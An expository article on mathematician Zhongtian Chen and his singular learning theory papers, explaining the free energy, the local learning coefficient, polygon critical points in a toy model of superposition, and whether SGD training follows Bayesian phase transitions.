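# Zhongtian Chen: mathematics at the University of Melbourne and singular learning theory

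## Zhongtian Chen's public record and the theory behind the research

Zhongtian Chen is a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory. This is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Chen's public record consists mainly of two papers with the mathematician Daniel Murfet. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies sudden changes during learning in a very small network. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) examines what a standard measure of model complexity detects in language models.

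### Affiliations and collaborators

The first paper, from October 2023, gives Chen's student email address at the University of Melbourne and an affiliation with its School of Mathematics and Statistics. A first-page note marks Chen and Edmund Lau as equal contributors. The second paper, from April 2025, still lists Chen at the University of Melbourne, with no department or title, and lists Murfet at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Web searches under Chen's full name have not turned up a degree, a thesis, a formal supervisor or a current post, so the April 2025 affiliation is the latest known.

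Chen's student address and papers with Murfet do not establish which degree Chen was enrolled in or whether Murfet was the supervisor. Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, has a list of master's theses. Chen's name is not on a version that runs to October 2022, but the first paper came out a year after that, so the omission means little. No talk, post or interview by Chen alone has turned up. Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, is a podcast interview that introduces the field. It covers phase transitions, the measurement of complexity and what the theory might offer AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

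The 2023 paper has five authors. Lau, who also had a Melbourne student address at the time, had led another paper that year, with Susan Wei and Murfet, on the complexity measure used in both of Chen's papers. Jake Mendel gave a private email address and no institution. No current position was found for Lau or Mendel. Wei is an associate professor in the econometrics and business statistics department at Monash University, also in Melbourne. Wei's curriculum vitae dates that post to 2024, after six years as a lecturer at the University of Melbourne.

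Murfet worked at Melbourne on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic before turning to statistical learning theory. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he describes leaving academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. In 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, a non-profit that brings together researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Chen is not among the seven founders named in the launch announcement.

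Chen's closest visible ties outside the university are to developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In lecture notes from April 2024, *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur credits Murfet and ten collaborators, including Chen, with the recent applications of the theory to this programme. In the 2023 paper, Chen and the other authors thank Jesse Hoogland, Liam Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts for discussions and feedback. Hoogland co-founded Timaeus and became its executive director, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*. Carroll wrote a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks under Murfet in 2021 and now works at the Gradient Institute with joint funding from Timaeus, according to the Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Farrugia-Roberts finished a Melbourne master's thesis on degeneracy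 in neural networks in October 2022. Carroll and Lau later wrote a post on the forum LessWrong that Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes as a distillation of the 2023 paper.

The two papers mention AI safety only briefly. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues call phase transitions and emergent structure "an interesting avenue for fundamental progress" in interpretability and AI safety. For the safety claim, they cite the post by Hoogland, Murfet and others that set out developmental interpretability. In their introduction, Chen and Murfet describe the geometry of a network's loss, and its relation to structure in the data, as "a promising path towards interpretability and applications in AI safety". Both joint statements express a hope about where the mathematics may lead, but neither commits Chen to a view on how dangerous AI is or what anyone should do about it.

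### Loss, posterior and singular models

Both papers treat a neural network as a statistical model. The network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a point w in a space of d dimensions. For each w, the model assigns a probability p(x|w) to every possible observation x. Given n observations x₁, …, xₙ, the loss is the average surprise:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|w)

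The loss on a finite sample is low when the model gave high probability to the data in that sample. The population loss L(w) averages the same quantity over the true data distribution instead.

Ordinary training searches for a single w with low loss. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters downhill in small steps, each computed from a small batch of the data. A Bayesian learner keeps every parameter in play and spreads probability over all of them. It starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution that reflects no data, and after n observations arrives at the posterior, which is proportional to

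exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w)

Because of the factor n in the exponent, a given difference in loss has a larger effect on the posterior as data accumulate. Suppose two parameters have the same prior density, but one has a loss 0.01 higher than the other. The worse parameter's posterior density is about 37% of the better one's at n = 100, and less than 0.005% at n = 1,000.

Most models in textbook statistics are regular, meaning they have one best parameter and the loss curves upward from it in every direction, like a bowl. As the sample size n grows, the posterior concentrates around this parameter and approaches a Gaussian, whose width follows from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

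Even tiny neural networks do not fit this picture. For example, a network with two parameters, a and b, might multiply its input x by b and then by a, so that its output is abx. If the correct output is always zero, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These pairs form two crossing lines in the plane, and the loss is proportional to a²b². At every point on either line, the loss has no curvature in at least one direction, so the determinant of the Hessian is zero. The point where the lines cross is a singularity in the geometric sense, because the set of solutions is not a smooth curve there.

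A model with this kind of degeneracy is singular, and the usual approximations fail for it. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve, requires dividing by the determinant of the Hessian, which is zero for such a model. In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of deep learning theories that use formulas meant for regular models. Singular learning theory replaces those formulas with tools from algebraic geometry that still work when the best parameters form a set with corners and crossings.

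### Free energy as fit plus complexity

The central quantity in the theory is the free energy. To compute it, one adds up the unnormalised posterior weight of all parameters and takes minus the logarithm:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral can run over the whole parameter space or over one region of it. Because of the minus sign, a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. Watanabe proved that for large n, and under technical conditions that singular models can satisfy,

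Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

where w₀ is a best parameter in the region, λ is a positive number called the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Dropping the smaller terms leaves F ≈ nL + λ log n. The first term measures fit, and the second is a charge for complexity. In a regular model with d parameters λ equals d/2, and the two terms together are half of the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that statisticians have long used to choose between models. In a singular model λ can be much smaller, so a count of parameters overstates the charge.

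Model selection normally compares separate models, but Chen and colleagues, following Watanabe, use it to compare regions inside a single model. They divide the parameter space into regions, each around one candidate solution, and apply the formula to each region with its own loss and λ. A region's posterior weight is proportional to the exponential of minus its free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy usually holds most of the posterior, and the total free energy is close to that minimum.

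In a hypothetical example, solution A has a loss 0.05 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 1. A's penalty for poorer fit is 0.05n, and B's penalty for greater complexity is log n (logarithms are natural throughout). At n = 50 these penalties are 2.5 and 3.9, so the posterior puts more weight on A, the simpler but less accurate solution. At n = 200 they are 10 and 5.3, so it puts more weight on B. The switch happens near n = 90. The solutions themselves don't change, but accuracy matters more as the data increase, because n grows faster than log n.

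Chen and colleagues call this mechanism internal model selection, and the jump of the posterior from one region to another a Bayesian phase transition. The critical sample size is the sample size at which the jump occurs. As the sample size increases, the posterior should generally move from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. In their paper, they test that prediction in a toy network and examine whether SGD follows a similar path.

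The 2023 paper acknowledges that the formula describes the limit of very large n, whereas a transition happens at a particular, finite n. When n is small, the bounded remainder, which includes the effect of how much prior weight each region received, can shift the critical sample size considerably. In the invented example, adding 1 to the free energy of B would move the tipping point from about 90 to about 115. Theory alone may not be enough to determine whether the formula is accurate in a given range, so the authors also sampled the posterior directly.

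### The local learning coefficient

The number λ for the neighbourhood of one solution is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It has a geometric definition that does not mention posteriors at all. Take a solution w* and a small ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. Choose a tolerance ε and collect all the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set, weighted by the prior. As the tolerance tightens towards zero the volume shrinks, and the theory guarantees that it shrinks in proportion to

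ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some positive rational number λ and some positive whole number m. The exponent λ is the LLC. The m is the same multiplicity that appears in the free energy formula.

For example, the one-parameter losses w² and w⁴ both have their minimum at w = 0. The loss w² is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). For w⁴, the interval has width 2ε^(1/4).

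| Loss | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

The models with losses w² and w⁴ each have one parameter, but when the tolerance becomes 10,000 times stricter, the set of nearly-as-good parameters shrinks a hundredfold for w² and only tenfold for w⁴. The loss w² is regular, and its λ is d/2 = 1/2, where d = 1 is the number of parameters. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so it is singular, and its λ is only 1/4.

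The same exponents appear in the free energy as the coefficients of log n. With a flat prior, the integral of exp(−nw²) over the line is √π · n^(−1/2), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant. The integral of exp(−nw⁴) is a constant times n^(−1/4), so its negative logarithm is ¼ log n plus a constant. At n = 10,000, the flatter minimum (w⁴) has about ten times as much posterior weight as the sharper one (w²), although both fit the data perfectly.

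The volume exponent λ can be understood as a measure of complexity because it reflects how precisely the parameters must be specified to get a good model. A flat solution is simple in this sense because its parameters can be specified less precisely. If the acceptable parameters make up a fraction V(ε) of the space, specifying that set takes about −log V(ε) units of information, which is roughly λ log(1/ε). With n observations, the smallest loss difference that the data can resolve is of the order of 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n gives λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy formula.

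The two-parameter network with loss a²b² illustrates the role of m. Near a typical point on either of its two lines of solutions, only moving off the line raises the loss, so m = 1 and the LLC is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular two-parameter model. Where the lines cross, the LLC is still 1/2, but the area of the acceptable set gains a factor of log(1/ε), so m = 2. This extra area slightly lowers the free energy at the crossing through the −(m − 1) log log n term.

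### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute such volumes directly for a network with millions of parameters. Exact values are hard to derive even for deep linear networks, which are networks with the nonlinear steps removed. Lau, Wei and Murfet therefore proposed an estimator in their 2023 paper, and both of Chen's papers depend on it. Chen and Murfet write it as

λ̂ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) over samples − Lₙ(w*)]

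The samples come from a version of the posterior confined to the neighbourhood of w*. The inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the data, rather than random noise, affect the sampling. The estimate is the average rise in loss when the parameters are randomly perturbed around the solution, multiplied by nβ.

This recovers the right number for the one-parameter losses. For w², the samples follow a density proportional to exp(−nβw²), so w² averages 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise in loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. With n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, the value that Lau, Wei and Murfet used, the average rises are about 0.00046 and 0.00023. The samples around the flatter minimum spread roughly five times as far from zero, but their average extra loss is only half as large.

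Drawing the samples is the hard part. The method in both papers is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting at w*, the sampler repeatedly changes the parameters by

(step size / 2) × [−nβ × gradient of the loss on a batch + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise

The gradient term pushes the parameters towards lower loss. The term with γ pulls them back towards w* like a spring, and a larger γ keeps them closer to it. The noise, whose variance equals the step size, stops the parameters from settling. When the steps are small enough, the sampler visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the localised posterior. The estimator uses the average of the losses recorded along the way.

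The experimenter still has to choose β. It cancels out in the one-parameter examples, and a theorem of Watanabe's supports using any fixed multiple of 1/log n when n is large. With real networks, researchers have often used values other than 1/log n because the sampler behaves better. Chen and Murfet's 2025 paper examines, among other things, how this choice affects the estimate for language models.

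A second difficulty is that the definition requires w* to be a minimum of the loss, but a network is seldom at one during training or even at the end of it. If the sampler finds lower losses nearby, the bracket in the estimator turns negative, and so does the estimate, although a true LLC is always positive. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at the most degenerate solutions of their toy network, where they ran 500 SGLD steps per estimate on the full dataset. They report that removing these would take further tuning, but that the ordering from more to less degenerate was still correct. The ordering matters most for the paper's argument, since its claim about SGD is that complexity rises as the loss falls. The size of any single estimate is less reliable than the ordering.

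*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) showed that the method scales by applying a version of the estimator to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, to image models and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Chen's first paper studied a network so small that Chen and coauthors could derive λ exactly for several of its solutions and check the free energy formula without the estimator.

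## Polygons in a toy network and jumps in the Bayesian posterior

### The toy model of superposition

The network in the 2023 paper comes from interpretability research. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built it for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a famous person in a text. In the toy model the features are numbers in a list, so the experimenter knows exactly which features there are to represent.

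The input x is a list of c numbers, one per feature. The network compresses the list to r numbers, with r smaller than c, and then rebuilds it:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with r rows and c columns, Wᵀ is its transpose, and b is a list of c biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When r = 2, each column Wᵢ is an arrow in the plane that represents feature i. If only feature i is active, with strength μ, then output j is

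ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)

The correct value is μ for output i and zero for every other output. If the arrows for i and j are less than 90° apart, their dot product is positive and some of feature i leaks into output j. At wider angles the dot product is negative and ReLU removes the leak. A negative bias removes small leaks, but it also removes weak signals from the correct output.

Elhage and colleagues found that when features are often active together, a network with two hidden dimensions represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When features are rarely active, leaks do less damage, and the network represents extra features at other angles. Chen and colleagues studied the limiting case, in which each input has exactly one active feature. They treat all features as equally important, choose the active one at random, and draw its strength μ uniformly between 0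 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and f(x), averaged over these inputs.

### An exact formula for the loss

With one active feature at a time, the population loss breaks up into integrals over the single number μ. Suppose that the dot product a = Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive and the bias b of output j lies between −a and 0. The leak from feature i appears only when μ exceeds −b/a, and its average squared size is

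∫ (aμ + b)² dμ from −b/a to 1 = (a + b)³ / 3a

The full formula adds up terms like this one, with switches that record which outputs are on. For most neural networks, researchers can only estimate the population loss from samples. Here Chen and coauthors could calculate it exactly at any parameter, differentiate it to find where the slope is zero, and differentiate again to see in which directions it curves. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the loss for similar autoencoders with power activation functions. These bounds are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

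### Regular polygons as critical points

A critical point is a parameter at which every partial derivative of the loss is zero. Chen and colleagues found that when the network has two hidden dimensions, many critical points are regular polygons. In a standard k-gon, k arrows have the same length and point to the corners of a regular polygon, and their outputs share one bias. The other c − k arrows have zero length and their outputs have negative biases, so the network always outputs zero for those features.

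The paper proves that the standard k-gons with four to eight corners are critical points for any number of features c ≥ k. For five or more corners, symmetry reduces the problem to two polynomial equations in the shared length and the shared bias, which the authors solved numerically. Another theorem shows that, near a polygon that leaves some features unused, the unnormalised loss is that of a network with only k features, plus a constant 1 for each unused feature.

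In a network with six features, the 5-gon has arrows of length 1.17 and a shared bias of −0.28. It reconstructs five features well, with an average squared error of about 0.016 when one of them is active, but the error is 0.333 when the sixth is active. The 6-gon's neighbouring arrows are only 60° apart, so it needs a stronger bias, −0.62, to suppress the leaks. Its error is about 0.048 for every feature, three times the 5-gon's error on its five. Averaged over all six features, the loss is 0.06874 for the 5-gon and 0.04819 for the 6-gon.

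In some variants of the k-gons, an unused feature has a positive bias of 1/(2c) instead of a negative one. The feature is active in one input out of c with a mean strength of 1/2, so this bias equals its average value and is the best constant guess. The paper marks each such bias with a plus sign, so the 5⁺-gon has five corners and one constant guess. A 4-gon can also have corners with biases so negative that their outputs never switch on, which the paper marks with minus signs. For six features this gives 18 families: the 6-gon, the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and 15 kinds of 4-gon. The paper does not claim that the list is complete.

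For more than eight features, there are only conjectures about whether the polygon that uses every feature is a critical point. The authors checked every c from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of 4 and found no solution to the two equations. For multiples of 4 up to 204, plots of the equations always showed a solution. They therefore conjecture that, in this range and beyond, the c-gon is a critical point exactly when c is a multiple of 4.

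Neural networks do not always arrange features in polygons. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already described pentagons and tetrahedra, and Elhage and coauthors thought there was "a good chance" that the pattern was partly specific to their model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the shapes change with the training objective and the data, and that correlated features can produce clusters and cycles instead. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues give a more general account of the toy model, deriving both the polygons and the higher-dimensional shapes from the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of matrices built from W. The polygons were useful to Chen because they gave a list of candidate solutions with exact losses.

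### Counting the constrained directions

The other number needed for each solution is its LLC. At the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, the loss either curves upward or stays exactly flat in each direction, so the LLC is half the number of directions in which it curves.

With six features, W has 12 entries and b has 6, so there are 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change their dot products, so the loss stays the same and one direction is flat. At the 6-gon, the loss curves in the other 17 directions, so the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5.

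The 5-gon has three more flat directions than the 6-gon because its sixth bias can take any negative value, and the two coordinates of its sixth arrow can vary a little without switching on any output. That leaves 14 curved directions and an LLC of 14/2 = 7. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the LLC as an effective parameter count that accounts for degeneracy. In that sense, the 6-gon uses three more parameters than the 5-gon.

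The 5⁺-gon lacks this freedom because its constant guess is optimal only if the sixth bias is exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow is exactly zero. Its LLC is therefore 8.5, the same as the 6-gon's, but its loss of 0.06180 is higher.

These exact values also provide a check on the sampling estimator. With hand-tuned step sizes and 10,000 steps per chain, the estimator gave 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, between 6% and 17% too high. The paper has only estimates for the 4-gons with six features, because the second derivatives of the loss at a 4-gon depend on the direction of approach and the usual count does not apply.

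### When the posterior should switch

Chen and colleagues treat the surroundings of each polygon as one of the competing regions, or phases. To leading order, the phase with the lowest nL + λ log n wins:

| n | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its LLC is higher by 1.5, so the posterior favours the two equally when 0.02055n = 1.5 log n. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states the same condition in general form: the simpler solution dominates the posterior until n/log n reaches the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 73, so n ≈ 445. The 5⁺-gon should not dominate at any n, because it is as complex as the 6-gon and fits worse.

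A Bayesian transition usually lowers loss and raises complexity, as in the step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. But if two phases have equal loss, lower-order terms determine which one dominates the posterior, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that complexity can then fall as n grows.

The paper's own prediction for the crossing is 601 rather than 445, entirely because it includes a constant term for the prior. The experiment uses a standard normal prior, whose density falls off as exp(−‖w‖²/2), so it favours small parameters. The 6-gon has more arrows, longer arrows and larger biases. Half its squared length is 6.38, against at least 3.62 for the 5-gon, which makes the prior density about 16 times lower at the 6-gon. Adding the difference of 2.75 to the 6-gon's side of the equation moves the crossing to 601. According to the paper, the constant terms are not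 well understood, and the prediction assumes that the prior makes the leading contribution.

### Sampling the posterior

To test the prediction, the authors drew samples from the whole posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain method that, like SGLD, visits regions in proportion to their probability. For each n they generated ten datasets. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset. They then sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and the number of positive biases.

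The 5-gon held the largest share of the posterior at n = 500, and the 6-gon overtook it between n = 600 and n = 700. At n = 1,000 the 6-gon was well ahead, followed by the 5-gon and then a small number of 5⁺-gons. The posterior therefore jumped between the two predicted solutions in the predicted order.

The close numerical match with 601 is weaker evidence, because the paper is inconsistent about a factor of 1/2. It defines the model's likelihood as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the loss that belongs in the free energy is half the squared error. But the losses in the paper, 0.06874 and 0.04819, are full squared errors, and the calculation of 601 uses them as they stand. Keeping the half cuts the gap in loss to about 0.0103, and the 6-gon then needs roughly twice as much data to catch up:

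| Loss used | Crossing without constants | Crossing with the prior term |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error, as in the paper | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error, as in the stated likelihood | 1,010 | 1,317 |

According to the paper's appendix, the sampler used the likelihood with the factor of one half, in which case the prediction to compare with the observed 600 to 700 is about 1,317. If the code used the full squared error instead, the prediction is 601. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

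The omitted constants could be large enough to explain the difference. To lower the prediction from 1,317 to about 650, they would have to favour the 6-gon by about 5.8 units of free energy. One of them is easy to calculate, because each curved direction multiplies the posterior weight of a phase by √(2π). The 6-gon has three more such directions, which favours it by 2.8 units. In the version without the half, however, the same correction would cancel the prior term and return the prediction to about 445. The free energy formula therefore predicts the order of the phases correctly and the sample size to within a factor of about two, but the agreement to within 100 samples may be a coincidence.

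The comparison uses a large-n formula when n is a few hundred, and Chen and colleagues add other cautions. Their classifier is imperfect because a posterior sample can have five corners without being close to the 5-gon. To check it, they removed rotations and relabellings of the features, projected the samples onto a plane and inspected the clusters by eye. Above about n = 400, the samples lay close to known polygons. Below that, the posterior is more spread out, more samples fall near the boundaries between regions, and high-loss 4-gons that the main comparison leaves out begin to matter. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the match between theory and experiment in that range.

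The method also fails when n is large. At n = 4,000 the posterior is so concentrated around each polygon that most chains stayed near their starting points, many of them at the 5⁺-gon, and the proportions reflected those starting points. At the sample sizes used for the main result, each chain moved between several phases, and the chains passed the authors' checks.

Chen and coauthors repeated the experiment with fewer features. With four features, the 4-gon reconstructs every input perfectly, and it dominated the posterior at every n they tried. With five, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grew. The 4⁺-gon, which has lower loss but higher complexity than the plain 4-gon, never dominated, as the formula had predicted.

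## Whether ordinary training follows the Bayesian transitions

SGD follows a single parameter setting and goes over a fixed set of data many times, so a jump in the posterior does not by itself imply anything about SGD. But when the toy network is trained with SGD, its loss also often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange. Chen and colleagues examined whether these plateaus correspond to the same polygons that dominate the posterior. They define a dynamical transition as a move from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another without passing near a third.

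### Two sets of training runs

Both sets of runs use six features, two hidden dimensions and 1,000 training points. In the first set, the authors started from a 4-gon with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01). They chose this starting point so that SGD would soon pass through high-loss critical points, which makes transitions easier to observe. They trained for 4,500 epochs, or passes through the data, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, for a total of 225,000 steps. In the second set, they took 400 starting points from posterior samples at n = 100 and trained from each for 5,000 epochs.

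In both sets, the loss settled at levels that match known critical points. At each transition the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. The paper lists eight distinct transitions: six between variants of the 4-gon, one from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, and one from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. The longest path has four plateaus and begins at the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, a square in which one corner's output never switches on and both unused features have constant outputs.

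| Plateau | Features reconstructed | Constant guesses | Outputs always zero | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| 4⁺ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 | 8.5 |

The losses follow from the exact formula. The first two LLCs are estimates, with standard deviations of 0.65 and 1.53, and the last two are exact.

In the first two steps of this path, a feature that had only a constant nonzero output becomes a corner of the polygon. The other five transitions between 4-gons follow the same pattern. Features whose output is always zero stay that way, because an output that is zero for every input contributes no gradient. The step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is the exception, and SGD could take it only if the sixth output was still nonzero for some inputs. This is hard to check because none of the individually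 plotted runs is labeled with this step.

Transitions were also uncommon. The appendix shows every run with a transition among 30 random seeds, and there are seven.

Ordinary training usually begins from small random weights, so the experiments' choice of starting points limits what they can show about it. A run that starts near a 4-gon already has the arrows at right angles, so it cannot show whether SGD would find that arrangement on its own. The second set has more varied starting points, but they come from the posterior at a small sample size, which favours simple solutions. A run that begins at a simple solution has little room to become simpler, so some of the rise in complexity may come from how the starting points were chosen.

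Some LLC estimates along these runs are negative because, at the most degenerate 4-gons, the sampler sometimes moved to a different polygon with lower loss. For the separate estimates at known polygons, the authors used step sizes between 20 and 2,000 times smaller and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the losses fell below that of the starting point. They could not do this during training because they did not know in advance which polygon a run would reach. As a result, only the order of the estimates within a run is informative.

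### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." Here α and β are two regions of parameter space, and the antecedent is a Bayesian transition between the same two regions.

The requirement is fairly weak, because the paper counts a Bayesian transition whenever two regions swap places in a ranking by posterior weight, even if a third region is ahead of both. For example, according to the free energy formula, the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon swap places near n = 1,600, when the 6-gon already holds most of the posterior. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the formula still gives the 5-gon about 30 times the weight of the 5⁺-gon, so SGD moved to a solution with less posterior weight at that sample size. This is compatible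 with the hypothesis, which does not match training steps to sample sizes, but it rules out the simpler idea that SGD always moves toward the region with the most posterior weight at the current sample size.

The hypothesis is also only that SGD transitions have Bayesian counterparts, not the reverse. The posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as data accumulate, and SGD never made this move in the paper's experiments, but that does not refute the hypothesis. The paper suggests that a Bayesian transition may have no SGD counterpart if the two regions are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them, and that the move from 5 to 6 may have a low probability at each step. A more specific obstacle is that the sixth output is normally off at the 5-gon, so SGD has no gradient to follow towards a sixth corner.

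The paper's argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that critical points of the loss both determine where the posterior concentrates and shape the path of a system that moves downhill. The paper acknowledges that this does not make the transitions correspond, so it also checks each observed transition against the free energy formula. Since SGD transitions lower the loss, the two free energies will cross at some n if the LLC rises, provided that the constant terms do not interfere. For the step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, the paper puts the crossing near n = 380, assuming an LLC difference of 2. The free energies still cross with the values in the table above, which differ by only 1.2, but at about n = 240.

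The analysis was inconclusive for two of the eight transitions, one from the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁺⁻⁻-gon and the other from the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon. The estimated LLC rises by about 0.2 in the first and 0.07 in the second, while the standard deviations of the estimates are between 0.7 and 1. The crossings would also fall below n = 30, where the free energy formula is least reliable.

The six favourable cases are weaker support for the hypothesis than they appear, because almost any downhill step SGD could have taken between known polygons would have agreed with it. The 18 known families of critical points form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the member with the lower loss has the higher estimated LLC.

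An appendix to the paper derives a sharper prediction. If the transitions happen in the same order in training as in the posterior, and the constant terms do not matter, each successive step should lower the loss by less per unit of LLC. On the path in the table, the drops are 0.0292, 0.0286 and 0.0046 per unit. They shrink as predicted, but the first two are so close that the uncertainty in the LLC could reverse their order.

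### Does a result about the posterior apply to SGD?

Critics of singular learning theory question whether results about the posterior carry over to SGD in general, not only in the toy model. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubted the theory's significance, particularly as an explanation of why networks perform well on new data. In a reply under the post, *my impression of singular learning theory*, a commenter accepted that a Bayesian average gives most weight to singular points, because they have more volume around them, but saw no mechanism that would draw SGD to them. The commenter thought SGD might favour broad basins, but that the theory's distinctive claim concerns places where several basins meet.

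Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam replied to Skalse that the theory addresses a different question from the one many deep learning researchers want answered. Skalse does not reject every comparison between SGD and Bayesian learning, and had written *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) with three co-authors.

In the interview with Filan, Murfet conceded that moving from the posterior to SGD was "not a theoretically justified step at this point", and said he did not expect a solution soon. His defence was that the theory supplies predictions that researchers can check in trained networks.

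He also pointed to deep linear networks, where SGD starting from small weights tends to find a crude, low-rank approximation first and then raise the rank one step at a time. Murfet regards this as the same progression from simple to complex that the theory describes for the posterior. However, Chen and colleagues note that researchers had already explained it by gradient descent passing from one saddle point of the loss to the next. That explanation does not need a posterior, so a rise in complexity during training is not evidence for a specifically Bayesian cause.

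In later work, *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) try to supply the missing mechanism. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the degeneracies of the loss determine how easily the parameters spread. They conclude that, for reasonable settings of plain SGD, the long-run distribution of the parameters within a region is effectively the posterior at a different temperature, restricted to parameters SGD can reach. This partly answers the critics, but it applies only if SGD settles into a stable distribution, whereas a dynamical transition is a move from one region to another. The earlier preprint, *Almost Bayesian* (2025), leaves optimisers that adapt their step sizes to future work, although these are standard for large networks.

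*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) argues more informally that arguments like those of singular learning theory might apply well before training reaches a true minimum. SGD's steps are noisy, and once the remaining slope is smaller than the noise, SGD can no longer lower the loss on average. Many regions are then effectively flat for SGD even if they are not exactly singular.

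### Later tests in transformers and reinforcement learning

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* comes close to testing the hypothesis in a larger model, using transformers with about 2.65 million parameters. Each input was a sequence of number pairs generated by a hidden rule, or task, and the network had to predict the second number of each pair from the numbers before it. During training, the tasks came from a fixed set of M. The most accurate strategy is to memorise all M tasks and work out which one is in use. A simpler strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new tasks but is slightly less accurate on the training tasks.

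With M between 16 and 128, the transformers first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it towards memorisation. Under the hypothesis, the memorising solution should have lower loss and a higher LLC. Its loss was lower, and its estimated LLC rose with M, exceeding that of ridge regression from about the value of M at which the transformers began to approach ridge regression first. But the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because the trained networks only approximated full memorisation. The study measured the LLC only at the end of training and did not sample the posterior, so it supports the expected ordering but did not observe the Bayesian transition itself.

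With 362 or more tasks, the transformers reached ridge regression and stayed there. The Bayesian theory predicts that they should eventually switch to memorisation, because it is still more accurate. Like the missing step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, this is a Bayesian transition without an SGD counterpart, so it does not contradict the hypothesis. The paper lists several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but does not establish which is correct.

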